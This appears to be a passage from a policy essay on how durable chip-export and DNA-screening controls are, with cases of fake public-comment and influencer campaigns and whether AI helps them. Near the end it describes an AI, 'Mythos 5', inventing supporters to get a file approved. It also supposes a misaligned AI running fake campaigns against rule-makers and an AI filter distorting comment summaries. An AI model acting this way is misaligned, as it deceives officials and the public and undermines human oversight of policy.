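A president can't revoke a statute alone, but a statute makes a control more durable only if it specifies the control itself. The statute behind the current chip controls, the Export Control Reform Act, instead gives BIS the power to set the rules and leaves it almost free to change them, which is how the H200 decision could take effect without public comment. The AI Overwatch Act would specify a ban on Blackwell-class chips, but that ban could end after 18 months. Congress also passes a defense bill every year, so lawmakers who wanted to weaken the ban could use next year's bill just as its supporters are using this year's.

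Passing a statute doesn't guarantee that officials will enforce it. The Commerce Department would still decide how many inspectors to send abroad and which companies to investigate. Requiring it to report refusals and inspections to Congress would cost little and would at least make neglect visible.

Allied agreements make a reversal slower, because one government can't change its mind unnoticed. They work best when loosening the controls requires everyone's consent, as the exemption for India did. Japan and the Netherlands have restricted exports of chipmaking machines since 2023, but each runs its own licensing system and could relax it. More partners also mean more companies that stand to lose revenue. The Dutch firm ASML, which makes the most advanced of these machines, expects to earn about a fifth of its revenue in China this year. Negotiators have already softened the MATCH Act so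 that ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission, rather than being banned from doing so entirely.

Industry standards have the advantage of not depending on who wins an election. The DNA consortium's screening rules stayed in place when the federal framework fell into doubt. But a company can abandon a standard whenever it likes, and the firms that most need one often don't join. On November 30, three days before Huang's hearing, Nvidia announced that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to run software that can track its chips for government audits. That may be a useful safeguard, but Nvidia adopted it under intense pressure and could drop it once the pressure eases.

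Controls built into hardware outlast the policy that required them, at least in chips already sold. A new president who disliked location tracking could stop requiring it, but data centers would still hold millions of chips with trackers. However, a tracker only reports a chip's location, so it achieves nothing if the chip turns up in the wrong country and no official acts. The manufacturer might also be able to turn tracking off with a software update, in which case the control would depend on its engineers as well as on officials.

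A government can also try to create firms that profit from the control, as the chemical treaty did. Certified DNA suppliers and screening-software companies could lobby for screening after 2027. Stigler's warning applies to them, since a large supplier might push for certification that small competitors couldn't afford. Public funding for small firms' certification would reduce that risk.

These methods protect best in combination, because controls that depend on the same rule fail together. DNA screening could be backed by a condition on federal grants, a statute that covers private buyers, and an industry standard that applies in other countries. Chip controls are further from this kind of combination, because nearly all of them come from BIS.

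But a control that is hard to loosen is also hard to correct. If Congress had written the 2022 thresholds into law, closing the A800 gap would have required another law and might have taken much longer than a year. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not change its lists of monitored chemicals until 2019, after a former Russian spy was poisoned in England with a nerve agent that wasn't on them. The American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s would have done far more damage if nobody had been able to lift them.

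One compromise is to make controls slower to loosen than to tighten. BIS could still act quickly against a new risk, but would have to publish its reasons and wait before relaxing a rule. The AI Overwatch Act's 30-day window for Congress to block licenses has some of this effect. Slower loosening would not help with a rule that was too strict from the start, such as a DNA check that kept a vaccine laboratory waiting for a sequence during an epidemic. That would require a quick procedure for exceptions, which would make whoever grants them a target for lobbying.

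Regular review is another option. Trump's May 2025 order on biological research called for updating the screening framework at least every four years, which would limit drift but also let opponents know when to prepare. Lawmakers can reduce that danger by keeping the old rule in force until they adopt a new one, so that a missed deadline leaves an outdated control instead of none. The order had no clear provision of this kind, and a gap followed without Nvidia or any other company having to spend money to cause it.

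## What AI adds to campaigns against controls

Lobbying, trade bargaining and missed deadlines have weakened controls on chips and DNA without help from AI. AI makes this more likely only if it lets campaigners do something lobbyists can't already do, or makes an old method affordable to people who couldn't pay for it before. Most obviously, it makes faking public support cheaper. An official who gets a long personal letter can usually assume the writer cares about the subject, because writing it took effort. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* includes letters to elected officials and public comments on regulations among 50 cases where AI removes such effort.

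### An air-quality vote in Southern California

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7 to 5 against two rules on gas heating. The agency regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. The rules would have set rising sales targets for electric heat pumps and charged manufacturers a fee on gas appliances. The agency estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

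The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired it. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the local gas utility's parent company. He did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by GovTech, quotes CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, as saying the company contacted more than half a million people. If so, about 4 percent of them would have had to agree to send a message, which is believable if that took only a click or two.

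Even so, some of the messages look fake. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several came from a single CiviClick address but seemed to be from different people. Another thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders, and five answered. Two confirmed sending a message, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of named senders who knew nothing could be from about 15 to 95 percent. They probably weren't random, since someone surprised to hear about a message in their name has more reason to reply.

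Clevinger has denied using AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that his clients can use it to personalize messages. A Sierra Club campaigner told Takemura that he was highly skeptical of the denial. The agency did not conclude that AI had written the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. If Clevinger is right, AI added nothing to this campaign, and the case shows how much a firm can do with a database and ordinary mailing software.

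People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink went further in a sponsored article promoting his own work, saying the platform "made the ultimate difference". Other events before the vote may also have influenced the board. Almost 40 local governments had opposed the rules, the local US attorney had threatened a legal challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the opponents were worried about cost.

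Any of these could have moved a board member. The rules would have passed if two members had changed sides, so even a small influence could have been decisive. But the same is true of the legal threat and the mayors. Nobody can tell which of them mattered without knowing how each member would have voted if the emails had not come.

### Fake comments before chatbots

The best-documented case of faked public support in American rulemaking dates from 2017, before ChatGPT existed. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was considering whether to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that New York's attorney general found 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments the FCC received were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced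 more than 8 million of the fake comments, and a college student who wanted to keep the rules submitted about 7 million more with an automated script.

The Republic's *NY AG* reports that, according to internal documents, the industry paid for the comments to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The commission did repeal the rules, but Pai had proposed the repeal himself, so he needed little persuading. The FCC said he had not relied on the fake comments in drafting his proposal, according to Hot Air's *NY Attorney General finds 82% of public comments on net neutrality* (2021).

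Experts disagree about whether such floods change anything. American agencies usually have to invite comments on a proposed rule and consider them before finalizing it. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many people wrote. Both used to answer public comments as federal officials, and they say the useful comments in a large batch are the few substantive ones. But *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites research by Yackee and colleagues, who found that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content, and that businesses have an outsized influence on final rules.

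The comment form on Regulations.gov used to ask how many people a comment represented and accepted any number up to 999,999, so people could inflate the count without writing more comments. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on one proposal, whose total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a plan to change federal research grants, when the real figure was about 164,000. The government removed the question in September 2026.

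AI would mainly have made the 2017 fraud harder to detect. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that only 6 percent of the comments sent to the FCC were unique, and that seven texts accounted for 38 percent of the total. A language model can word every comment differently. It can also produce thousands of separate, plausible technical objections. Officials can set aside copies of a form letter, but they have to deal with new arguments, so these objections could delay a rule even if they changed nobody's mind.

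Public bodies are already getting more mail than they can easily handle. A Labour Party official who handles correspondence says that half the emails the party receives are at least partly written by AI, according to Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), which relays the British newspaper's report. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) found data consistent with widespread surges of this kind, but its method could not establish that AI caused them. Many of these messages presumably come from real people with real complaints, but they still make it harder for officials to notice a fake campaign.

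Chip controls are less exposed to this tactic than air-quality rules because the Bureau of Industry and Security can change them without asking for public comments. Anyone who wants to loosen them has to influence the administration or Congress.

### AI-written letters to legislators

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, the Cornell political scientists who wrote the Brookings article, tested whether legislators could tell AI letters from human ones. In 2020 they had students write letters for and against policies on six issues, such as gun control and taxes. They then had GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, write new letters based on the students' examples. They emailed 32,398 letters, about half of them written by AI, to roughly 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies.

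Legislators replied to human-written letters slightly more often than to AI-written ones, by about 2 percentage points overall. Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health. The AI letters did slightly better on education, though the difference could easily have been chance, and worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by up to 4 points. Some AI letters contained errors that revealed their origin, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father.

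Kreps and Kriner used replies to measure whether an office believed that a real constituent had written, and on that question the result is fairly strong. But a reply is almost no evidence that the letter changed anyone's position or vote, and legislators' staff often handle the mail. The students' letters are also a low standard for comparison, since a company that wants to influence a legislature can hire professionals.

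No newer field experiment on officials seems to have appeared, although current models write far better than GPT-3 did. A repeat might not favor AI as much as this improvement suggests, because officials have learned to expect machine-written mail. In McCabe's *Arguing with the machine*, for example, an elected representative writes that he won't treat "machine-generated political manifestos" as genuine contact from constituents. If many officials take that attitude, AI will weaken honest letters along with fake ones. That could help those with other ways to reach legislators, such as companies with lobbyists.

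### Fake accounts and paid influencers in the chip debate

In November 2026 Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies, ran two investigations of online campaigns about chip exports. One of them, *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, describes a network of more than 400 apparent sockpuppets on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They posed as day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist, among others. Since November 2025 they had posted thousands of times, mainly against export controls. Dozens of them had replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, the former official who had warned about Chinese subsidiaries buying Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had recently become aware of the accounts and had tried without success to identify their source.

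The second investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, concerns real people with large followings. It found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably received money to promote articles that mostly favored the AI industry. Only some of the articles were about chips. Others attacked AI companies as "woke" or argued against regulation, and three took a cautious view of AI.

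The evidence of payment comes from how the links worked. Clicking one took readers through a tracking address before they reached the article, and some of the final web addresses listed Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company, as the source of the visit. In an old version of its terms, the company promised influencers fees for tracked clicks and sign-ups. This is good circumstantial evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but it doesn't show who hired the company, which declined to comment.

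| Question | Fake accounts | Influencers |
|---|---|---|
| What did investigators observe? | More than 400 accounts that posted similar messages | More than 80 people who posted links with the same tracking |
| What did they infer? | An Israeli influence business that says it has closed was behind the accounts | Urban Legend paid for most of the posts |
| Who was the client? | Not established | Not established for most campaigns; one post named a group linked to OpenAI's president |
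| Did AI write the posts? | Not established | Not established; some related editorials on one website rated as largely AI-generated |
| Did they change anyone's mind? | Not established | Not established |

Both campaigns helped Nvidia's side of the argument, but that isn't evidence that Nvidia ordered them. Other companies and some governments would also gain from looser controls. The fake accounts promoted several causes, including a militia in Sudan's civil war, so their operators probably had more than one client.

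Their messages don't look very persuasive either. One account replied "Peabrains" to the House committee on China. Insults like this are unlikely to change a committee chairman's mind. They could make a position look unpopular, or make speaking out so unpleasant that some experts stop, but nobody has measured whether they had either effect.

### Who gains when campaigns get cheaper

Software that writes letters and comments for almost nothing saves Nvidia too little to matter. The company could earn as much as $50 billion a year from selling AI chips to China, according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*, and it already has lobbyists and access to the president.

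Cheap campaigns matter more to those who have no lobbyists or can't reveal who they are, such as foreign governments. Arab News, citing The New York Times, reports that Israel's government spent about $2 million on a campaign that used hundreds of fake accounts to post AI-generated comments aimed at American lawmakers. An Israeli watchdog said the campaign had no widespread impact. More recently, a Russia-linked operation used ChatGPT to build an imitation research institute, with papers and a list of real experts who had never agreed to be on it. Brandt says in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the operation's posts reached few people.

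The fake institute is still more worrying than the insults because it was aimed at people such as policy advisers, who might read a paper that voters would never see. The operation's small reach on social media is therefore weak evidence about whether the same method could mislead an adviser looking for research on chip exports.

By reducing the effort involved, AI can also help the large, scattered groups that benefit from controls to organize. Olson expected such groups to organize badly, but more of their members may take part if an AI can explain a proposed change to DNA screening and help them write an honest comment in five minutes. It is unclear how far this offsets the advantage to fake campaigns, which can invent supporters instead of needing real people to hear about the rule and decide to act.

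People have also faked support for controls. The student in the net neutrality case favored regulation. In August 2026, X said it had found suspected Chinese accounts spreading messages against American data centers, according to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. AI may therefore make policy less stable in both directions. But tightening a chokepoint later doesn't undo the harm of loosening it, because a helper who gets the DNA during a six-month gap keeps it after the rule returns.

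### Exposure and better filters

A campaign can hurt its own cause if someone exposes it. In January 2026, around a dozen conservative influencers suddenly began attacking the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would let Congress block some chip sales. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* found that they used many of the same phrases, and that two of them had typed "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I. Model Republic said it could not prove that anyone had paid them. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the bill's Republican sponsor, Brian Mast, then mocked them on X for copying Nvidia's talking points and "the same spelling error".

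The posts did not kill the bill, which is now attached to the annual defense bill. That doesn't mean the exposure helped it, just as the vote in California can't be credited to the emails there. The misspelling is the sort of error people make when they paste from a shared script. A campaigner who had asked an AI to write each post separately, in each influencer's own style, might have left no such clue. AI could therefore lower the rate of exposure, which is what made imperfect gates worth having in the worked model.

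Officials can use AI to defend against floods of comments. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes software that groups comments by the issues they raise. Staff could then count form letters as a sign of public interest without treating each one as separate evidence. This would reduce the effect of a flood even if every comment had different wording, because the software would group 10,000 versions of one objection together. Like a DNA maker's sequence check, it would work without anyone knowing who is behind the submissions.

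Detecting AI-written text works less well. Kreps and Kriner mention detectors with nearly 90 percent accuracy. If such a detector wrongly flagged 10 percent of human letters, an agency that received 20,000 of them would discard 2,000. Many honest people also use AI to write. A California bill, SB 1159, would let agencies ignore AI-generated comments, which might silence some of those people unless the bill distinguished a person's own opinion from one invented by AI.

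Checking that a commenter exists avoids this problem. The Southern California agency is considering this check, one of the few dedicated persuasion defenses that would directly protect a rule. Even asking for a postal code would make mass fraud somewhat harder. But stricter checks discourage people who fear for their privacy, and no identity check would stop a company from persuading 20,000 real people to click "send".

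*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* predicts that agencies will rely on powerful AI instead of human summaries of public comments. A misaligned AI filter could leave out the best argument for a control or present a weak objection as a serious one, without faking any letters. An agency can reduce this risk by having people read a random sample of the comments and compare it with the summary.

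### Whether public opinion protects a technical rule

A politician who openly campaigned to remove all controls on AI would be taking a risk, because most Americans are uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64 percent held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly.

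Public concern about AI doesn't give a particular control much protection. Someone can think that AI is developing too fast without having an opinion on whether Nvidia should sell the H200 to China, or whether DNA makers should screen orders of 50 nucleotides. The controls that weakened in 2025 mostly did so through suspensions, promised licenses and a missed deadline. Few voters would notice these changes and punish anyone for them.

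Opponents can also change what the argument is about. The influencers who attacked the AI Overwatch Act in January told their followers that Democrats were trying to take power away from President Trump, although every sponsor of the bill was a Republican. They didn't argue that AI should develop faster, so a Trump supporter who worried about AI could have accepted their message without giving up the worry. People who only mildly support controls are probably the most vulnerable to this kind of campaign, and an AI could write a different version of the message for each audience.

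Mild support can become strong when somebody organizes it. Marcum and Paine describe two proposals, on research grants and on how the census counts residents, that each drew more than 100,000 comments, though earlier versions of the same rules had attracted little attention. The new versions threatened things people already cared about, and in the census case organizers told them so. Anger over data centers had a similar effect in the midterms because people could see the buildings. DNA screening offers the public nothing comparable to see, so its supporters would have to explain the danger before they could mobilize anyone. Public opinion therefore probably protects it better against an open repeal, which would make the news, than against a quiet delay.

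### Campaigns that an AI starts itself

None of these cases is known to involve an AI campaigning against a control on its own initiative. Klink hired CiviClick, the broadband industry paid for its fake comments, and the student ran his own script. The clients behind the chip campaigns are mostly unknown, but the Midas Project traced both campaigns to businesses run by people. An AI may or may not have done this elsewhere, and one that hired a marketing firm online could look much like any other anonymous client.

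The closest example is how Mythos 5 treated the software maintainer. It invented supporters to get one file approved, not to change a rule, but a fake comment campaign uses the same basic technique. If a control stood in the way of its task, such an AI might use that technique on the people who set the control.

A misaligned AI could also wait longer than a company. Nvidia wants revenue this year, and it has to defend its conduct to shareholders and senators. An AI could spend years supporting every honest group that already opposed a control and let those groups make the arguments.

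### Evidence that could settle the question

The air-quality case would be the easiest to resolve. At the reply rate staff got, they would have to contact almost 14,000 of the supposed senders to get 400 answers, enough to estimate the share of fakes to within about 5 percentage points if the people who answered were typical. An investigator with legal powers could do better by obtaining CiviClick's records. New York's attorney general learned the purpose of the broadband campaign from internal documents, and similar records could show whether CiviClick used AI and who paid for the Nvidia posts, though not why seven board members voted no.

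Researchers could measure that kind of influence by asking agencies to run mock rulemakings. Some officials would receive a normal set of comments, and others would receive the same set with AI-written objections added. The officials would know that some comments might be fake, but not which ones. If the second group recommended weaker rules or took much longer to decide, AI would have had an effect. A third group should receive objections from professional lobbyists, so that researchers can see what AI adds to them.

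Legislators would be harder to study. A repeat of Kreps and Kriner's experiment with current models could compare AI letters with professional ones and record whether offices asked for a meeting or changed a public position. But sending fake letters about a pending bill would interfere with real lawmaking, so researchers would need to get consent in advance or choose issues that were not close to a vote.

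Watching which rules survive would take far too long. Suppose AI campaigns raised a control's yearly chance of repeal from 5 to 6 percent. Its chance of being repealed within ten years would rise from 40 to 46 percent, enough to matter to anyone relying on it. To detect the yearly difference reliably, researchers would need to follow about 8,000 comparable rules for a year with such campaigns and another 8,000 without them, but the United States has only a handful of controls on chips and DNA.
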